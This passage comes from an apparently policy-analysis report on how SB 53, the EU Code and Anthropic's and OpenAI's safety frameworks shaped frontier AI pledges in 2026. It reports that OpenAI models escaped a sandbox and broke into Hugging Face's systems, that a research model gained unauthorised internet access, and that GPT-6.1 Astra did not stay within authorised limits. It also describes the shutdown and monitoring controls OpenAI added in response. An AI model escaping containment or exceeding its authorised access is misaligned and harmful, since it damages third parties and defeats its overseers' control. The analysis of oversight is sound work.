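OpenAI's defence is weak on timing, because if the condition about autonomy was always part of the rule, OpenAI could have added it to the framework before it had a model that needed the exemption. SB 53 would have allowed that change with a published justification. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so an honest misreading would not be a complete defence. It is harder to say whether OpenAI misread its own rule, and no court has decided the question.

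The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. Still, a complaint that in 2025 would have affected only OpenAI's reputation was now a legal claim, and OpenAI had to explain what its framework meant.

### Why companies now keep separate compliance documents

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says that it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and that it still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) notes that Anthropic had already published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties.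 xAI uses one document for both purposes.

OpenAI's stated reason is that the laws have their own definitions and computing limits. Fines are probably a second reason, though OpenAI does not say so. A company can be fined for breaking its official framework, so its lawyers will want that document to promise only what the company is certain to do. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had shown the risk of using a more ambitious document as the official framework.

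One might expect the legal document to be weaker than the voluntary one throughout, but it isn't.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Manipulation | Removed in April 2025 | Included, but OpenAI has not yet defined its tiers |
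| Weaker safeguards if a rival has none | Allowed, under conditions | No such provision |
| Release | Only with sufficient safeguards | Only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Development | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | No explicit rule to halt |

The laws made OpenAI cover smaller disasters and resume covering manipulation, a risk it had dropped a year earlier. But OpenAI considers most manipulation dangers easier to handle by monitoring a model after release, so covering manipulation again has had little effect on release decisions so far.

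The last row matters most for the Seoul pledge. If OpenAI trained a model at the Critical level and continued developing it without suitable safeguards, it would break the Preparedness Framework, but since May 2026 it could argue that it had not broken the document that California enforces. The state could respond that the legal document allows OpenAI to approve a model for continued development where the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that it may not do so otherwise. The state could also argue that SB 53 defines a framework as any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which would include the Preparedness Framework. Both arguments are plausible, but the state would have a simpler case if OpenAI had kept a single document.

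A company can also now rewrite its voluntary document without giving California the justification that SB 53 requires for changes to the official one. The Seoul text still calls for a public explanation, but nobody can enforce this. The false-statement rule offers some protection because it covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk. It would apply if OpenAI falsely claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework, but not if OpenAI openly weakened it.

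### The Hugging Face attack and the limits of SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report this, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm.

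KQED also writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that is less certain. The law covers a model that uses deception to escape its developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI meant its test to elicit hacking and had not told the models to leave the test environment. But California would also have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

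Even a reportable incident does not have to become public, because companies report to the state in confidence and, from 2027, the state publishes only an anonymised annual summary.

Prosecutors therefore turned to older laws:

- **3 August:** Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), also demanded that OpenAI stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it could do so safely.
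- **September:** California opened a formal investigation. At the end of the month it served a subpoena that also covered other incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).
- **By early October:** Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reported.
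- **16 November:** California sued OpenAI. The claims described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) are that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

Most of the fifteen states in the August letter had Republican attorneys general, so members of the president's own party acted despite Washington's dislike of AI regulation. These cases could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. But they concern harm and negligence, so a company could lose one even if it had fully followed its safety framework.

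The attack also changed what OpenAI wanted from the law. In August the company asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had previously opposed the law. Wiener defended the law as strong in July but said by September that leaving out such an attack had been a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

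### Washington's attempts to override the states

SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it, so its survival depends partly on Washington. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) record the main attempts to override state AI laws:

- **1 July 2025:** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
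- **11 December 2025:** Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut states with "onerous" laws off from some federal broadband money.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **1 July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws.
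- **23 July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In June their earlier draft had proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

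The White House also intervened against a single bill, Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, with the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

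The federal government was thus indifferent to companies' voluntary pledges to publish safety plans, but it tried to stop a state from requiring such plans.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53, but the threat of one has had some effect. In May, Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The politics have since moved in the states' favour. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The National Governors Association also wants Congress to preserve the states' authority, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*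 reports. Trump could still veto such a bill, and the Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

### Did the laws secure the pledges or shrink them?

On one reading, the laws preserved the pledges. A large developer now risks a penalty if it skips its framework or publishes a model's safety report weeks late. Companies that had ignored the Seoul deadline signed the EU Code, and OpenAI's official framework covers risks that its voluntary one does not. These changes do not depend on the home government's support.

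The laws could instead give companies an excuse to do the minimum. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies, at a minimum, to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Once a company has a document that satisfies the law, it may see its voluntary promises as an unnecessary liability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause by July 2026, according to KQED's report on the Future of Life Institute's index.

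Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025 made some of their safeguards depend on rivals' behaviour. Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 existed in final form by then, so the timing does not support blaming the laws for the retreat. Anthropic, which dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, gave its competitors as the main reason, not its legal duties. A better criticism is that the laws did nothing to stop the retreat. They secured the promises that companies found easy to keep, but in the United States the harder promise, to stop building a model that is too dangerous, remained voluntary, as it had been in Seoul.

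## Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework any AI company had published. The new version no longer promised that Anthropic would stop developing or releasing a model it could not make safe enough. Anthropic gave the political climate as one of three reasons for the change, which no company had done when revising its promises in 2025. If the stated reasons were the real ones, this is the most direct evidence of how Washington's change of course affected a pledge.

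### The policy up to version 2.2

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that one company could not manage alone. The policy therefore relied on governments from the start, although Anthropic did not make its commitments conditional on their help.

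Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed in October 2024, five months after the company signed the Seoul commitments. Under this version, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. The company had to delay deploying any other model unless interim measures could make up for the missing safeguards.

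The commitment had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pause commitment to be unconditional.

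Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content related to chemical and biological weapons. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the standard it was applying for the first time. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of people bypassing a public model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

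By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on such risks for Opus 4.6 anyway. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

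### What version 3.0 promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
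| A model significantly helps expert-backed teams make new types | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| A widely trusted model could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the model's capabilities, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the model will not do so |
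| A model could double the pace of AI progress | Research better security, log all critical development work, test models' goals and safeguards, publish reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it promised to keep ASL-3 or something at least as robust. It also kept the executive role responsible for the policy and the channel for staff to report breaches. The changes affected future models. At higher thresholds, the old policy had required protection against theft of model weights by state-backed attackers. The new policy made this a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy without explanation.

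Version 3.0 also added two kinds of public document. One, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months. It assesses the danger from Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and explains why the company believes the benefits justify it. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk even if rivals' models make its own contribution small. If it continues despite such a risk largely because of what rivals are doing, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model at the highest threshold and leaves out information needed to judge the risk.

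The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments". It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to reach it.

What remains of the pause commitment is in an appendix on competitors. For a model at the highest threshold, Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations:

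- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument. The delay lasts until Anthropic's own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

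If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but does not have to delay anything.

If Anthropic and two rivals are all within a few months of the highest threshold, and one rival has poor safeguards, version 3.0 allows Anthropic to continue because it has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. A promise to stop is most needed in this situation, but version 3.0 doesn't include one. The old competitor clause might also have let Anthropic continue, but only by departing from a strict rule. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses this, because Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

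### Four revisions and a crossed threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that Anthropic was still free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July and still the latest in November, says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. No outsider could show that Anthropic had broken this promise, since it only has to consider a pause.

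Oversight became stronger in some respects. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each cut in a public Risk Report, but it guarantees the full report to only 200 employees, instead of everyone with ordinary clearance. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company.

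The thresholds kept changing too. Version 3.3 redefined the one for new biological and chemical weapons. A model must now substitute for scarce world-class experts, which sounds harder than the earlier "significantly help", but the weapon need only be about as bad as COVID-19 rather than far worse. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 changed the definition of a doubled pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better algorithms normally amount to a ninefold advance in a year, a doubled pace means an 81-fold advance in a year, which is two years' worth (9 × 9). Under version 3.4, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not indicate.

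On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, which bases the finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done. Anthropic's August Risk Report had estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

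Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have needed safeguards beyond ASL-3 before Anthropic could continue, unless the company used its competitor clause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to carry out the plans in the last row of the table, some of which were already under way. It had launched the security research by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met its goal for testing safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic therefore reached the most serious threshold in its policy without having to stop anything.

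### How much weight the three reasons can bear

Anthropic wrote that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. Passing them does not prove that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials could help, but by the time one finishes, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but concluded that it could not.

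It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, as the later disagreement over a factor of 1.97 confirms. That is a reason to define thresholds differently, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. When Anthropic was unsure, it had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept that rule. Its new thresholds have the same problem, since it redefined the one for automated research twice in less than five months.

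Anthropic's example of a safeguard that one company cannot achieve alone comes from the research organisation RAND, which ranks the security of model weights by level. RAND calls Level 5, which should stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and expects this level to require help from the national security community. This strongly supports the claim that some safeguards are out of one company's reach.

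However, the example goes further than the requirement Anthropic gave up. According to Williams and Freund, the next security standard in the old policy corresponded to Level 4, and even the industry recommendations in version 3.0 ask only for something close to Level 4. Anthropic may find Level 4 too costly to reach alone, but the RAND quotation doesn't show that Level 4 is impossible. Even if no company could secure a model well enough, a pause commitment exists for exactly that situation, and it requires the developer to wait before building the model.

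Anthropic described an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level. This fairly describes Washington since January 2025. A company that pauses may fall behind for good if there is no prospect of a law that restrains its rivals.

But the Trump administration can explain only part of the change. Anthropic had already broadened its competitor clause under Biden. It also complained of slow government action over the previous three years, and Biden was in office for nearly two of them. Outside Washington, lawmakers in California, New York and Europe had been passing AI laws, which Anthropic said in its announcement its policy had helped inspire. But none of those laws forces a rival to halt, so they did not solve the problem Anthropic described.

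Anthropic makes its main argument in the introduction to version 3.0. If careful developers pause while others continue, it argues, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This argument would apply under any government that did not restrain every serious competitor, including those abroad. It also assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the world safer, which a company in its position has a strong incentive to believe. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had "not yet arisen", which means it gave up the commitment in anticipation of a conflict.

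The list of reasons does not include money. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic had closed a $30 billion funding round at a $380 billion valuation on 12 February, twelve days before the new policy. The timing is weak evidence that the funding prompted the change, because a complete rewrite must have taken longer than twelve days. But a pause could have lost these investors a great deal of money. Most plausibly, Anthropic dropped its commitment because of competition, and Washington had removed the best reason to expect that competition to ease.

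### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published a personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the same day. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in its text that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

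Karnofsky is right about the text, but Anthropic helped create the impression that the commitment was binding. Its changelog for version 2.0 describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" and mentions no exception for rivals. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the commitment was binding. Readers who had studied the footnotes had no grounds to feel deceived in February 2026, but Anthropic had been content to let most people rely on the headline commitment.

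Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They consider the collective action problem real and doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the competitor clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

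Anthropic also reportedly argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, since admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. The November announcement fits this argument. Anthropic declared, based on forecasts, that it had met its most serious threshold when doing so no longer obliged it to stop. Critics can read the same announcement as proof that the threshold no longer constrains the company, and both readings may be correct.

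Williams and Freund mainly worry that Anthropic will be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report that admits to high risk will not attract the attention that a pause would have. They also fear that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat but not its new reports, and they object that Anthropic still largely judges its own work. METR's review of the August Risk Report partly answers the last objection, since METR is an outside body and contradicted Anthropic's public account after seeing the unredacted text.

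They add that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In October it faced criticism over a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law letting regulators block the training of dangerous models, in an essay that also announced a delay to Anthropic's next model.

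Nathan Calvin of Encode is less forgiving. He listed version 3.0 among the decisions that made him doubt what Anthropic stood for, because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied with his own list, which included support for SB 53, strict filtering of biological content, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive.

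Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. It is a weaker answer on the pause, because Anthropic made each choice when the occasion arose. A pause commitment is meant to settle the decision beforehand, so that outsiders need not trust the judgement of executives under pressure. Anthropic's prospectus suggests how strong that pressure is. In it, the company warns investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

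### Version 3 and the Seoul text

Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments requires a halt when no mitigation is enough, but Version 3.0 has no equivalent requirement. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy describes how Anthropic can proceed even when it considers the risk from the industry's models high, by arguing that its own models add relatively little to that risk.

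Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets companies set their own thresholds, and that its threshold is the point at which the risks outweigh the benefits. But in paragraph II companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and the thresholds in version 3.0 mostly trigger plans and reports. By Anthropic's reasoning, a company could accept any level of danger if it expected large enough benefits, so paragraph IV would restrict companies very little.

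The old policy did not fully match paragraph IV either. Anthropic had broadened its competitor clause after signing in Seoul, so the promise it dropped in February 2026 was already weaker than the one it had made there.

The change is consistent with the Seoul commitments if the clause that allows approaches to evolve covers the promise in paragraph IV. Anthropic met the clause's requirements unusually well, with a long explanation, a changelog and an archive of earlier versions. Only the first of its reasons is mainly about science, but the clause allows other reasons. The better reading, however, is that the promise is a fixed limit, and on that reading Anthropic's framework has fallen short of the pledge since February 2026.

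Neither the announcement nor version 3.4 mentions the Seoul commitments, so Anthropic has not renounced them in either document. Anthropic still passes the standing and publication tests, but although its reporting has improved, it fails the content test on the promise to halt.

### The Pentagon's demand

The dispute that led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk took place in the same weeks. The Pentagon wanted the company to lift its limits on the military's use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic kept both limits, and the designation threatened its business with the military and military contractors. Amodei's reply to Calvin also cited this dispute, and Mowshowitz counts Anthropic's refusal among the decisions that came at substantial cost.

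Anthropic therefore resisted an order but gave up a promise that nobody in government is known to have asked it to drop. Obeying the Pentagon would have meant publicly giving in, whereas Anthropic could present version 3.0 as a considered response to circumstances. Refusing the Pentagon also meant that Anthropic might lose customers, but it could still train better models, while a pause would have let its rivals overtake it. One company's behaviour cannot show which difference mattered more, but it does count against the assumption that open hostility from a home government is always the harder test for a pledge. Indifference can do more damage when keeping a promise would put a company behind rivals that are not held to it.

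## Training pauses and withheld models, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models and held back a new one, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is the best public evidence so far on the test of conduct, because each time the company lost time in a close race. OpenAI's safety framework required some of OpenAI's actions, and security incidents prompted most of the others. State prosecutors were also pressing OpenAI from August on.

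### OpenAI's first halt and the finding about Astra

After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume, according to its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

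On the night of 6 August, OpenAI was testing Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack, and found it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

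On 18 August a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so, and said that the safeguards were now good enough for release. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

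OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), less than four weeks after the August finding. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

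### The second halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access despite isolation measures that should have prevented it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (The Insider).

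The September incident happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run with security it considered adequate. Whether or not the model involved was part of that run, the company had spent weeks strengthening its research systems and still missed a gap. The two halts are good evidence that OpenAI was willing to stop, but they give less reason to trust its judgement about when to restart.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Of OpenAI's decisions in these months, this one comes closest to the restraint that the Seoul commitments describe, since the company gave up sales of a planned product because of poor test results.

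On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The post also described the safeguards OpenAI had introduced since July. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Frontier models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the research systems so that staff can find weaknesses first.

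Another new safeguard, a central control system called Control Room, can stop any research job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output until it works again. The Insider adds that any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. OpenAI conceded that the new requirements slow its releases.

### What the Preparedness Framework required

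| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access | No, only a review of the safeguards that had failed |
| July to August | Paused reinforcement learning on upcoming models for two weeks | Not clearly; OpenAI had not yet placed any model at Critical |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security | Yes, and on a strict reading it required more |
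| Until 28 August | Held back its largest run, for future versions of Astra | Partly; a model forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development |
| August | Required monitoring when models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or better train or take tests with tools | No |
| September | Limited access to Astra's hacking abilities | It required sufficient safeguards before release; restricting access is one it lists |
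| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | Only for models at Critical whose safeguards were no longer sufficient |
| September on | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably, since safeguards must also cover a model that acts without authorisation |
| September on | Began preparing a safety case, a structured argument about risk, for frontier training | No |

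The pause of 7 August is the hardest to grade. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at Critical until it has specified suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. But OpenAI halted only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, which it was still defining in the weeks that followed. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until those requirements were complete.

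OpenAI could answer that the rule applies only once a model has reached Critical, and that it did not make that finding until 1 September. For a model that seems likely to reach that level, the framework calls for work on safeguards and extra protection during development, and OpenAI provided both. Under this reading, OpenAI probably complied with the wording, but a company can also keep training a suspect model for weeks while it decides how to classify it.

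Outsiders also have no fixed standard for checking OpenAI's decision to release Astra. The company's framework sets out the High standard in an appendix but leaves the Critical standard to be specified later. OpenAI then specified the Critical standard internally, judged Astra against it and announced that Astra had passed. Its posts describe many of the safeguards, but critics who thought them too weak could not point to a published requirement that OpenAI had missed.

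Most of the halts that followed incidents went further than the framework. When safeguards turn out not to work as expected, the framework calls only for OpenAI to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The new monitoring also goes beyond the framework. OpenAI estimated that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use while running.

OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in any of its three August and September posts on Astra, although it had reason to want the exemption. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said at the end of November that it had paused at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company that doesn't know what its rivals are doing cannot supply the rigorous confirmation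 that the clause requires, so the conditions OpenAI attached to the clause in 2025 may have had some effect. OpenAI has not said that it considered using the clause.

### The preparedness team and the unfinished rewrite

While OpenAI was pausing work under the framework, it was also breaking up or rearranging the team behind it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI gave the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity, and called the change streamlining before a stock market listing.

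OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin points out that this is largely the arrangement the Financial Times had described, so the dispute is mostly about whether these people still form a team. The change does not breach the framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leaders make decisions. The practical worry is that specialists who each follow one subject may miss dangers that arise from a combination of abilities, such as hacking skill in a model that can also speed up AI research.

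OpenAI announced on the same day that it was rewriting the framework and would involve outside organisations in the revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explains that models were reaching levels that had been only hypothetical when the document was written. OpenAI had said in the framework in April 2025 that it expected to revise the document before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI had not promised to revise it by then, but the purpose was presumably to have the rules ready before the company needed them.

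As far as the public record shows, no new version had appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gave early guidelines on the documents the company thinks a developer should have before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said that a framework to codify the practices was still in progress. OpenAI did update its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

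OpenAI's practice in late 2026 was therefore stricter than its framework in several respects, but the stricter rules appeared only in blog posts. A company can abandon such rules more quietly than it can rewrite its framework. In the November post, OpenAI also says its decisions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the framework makes that group responsible for assessing the safeguards of any model at High or Critical. This could be loose wording, and the new version of the framework will show whether the group has lost authority.

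### Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI

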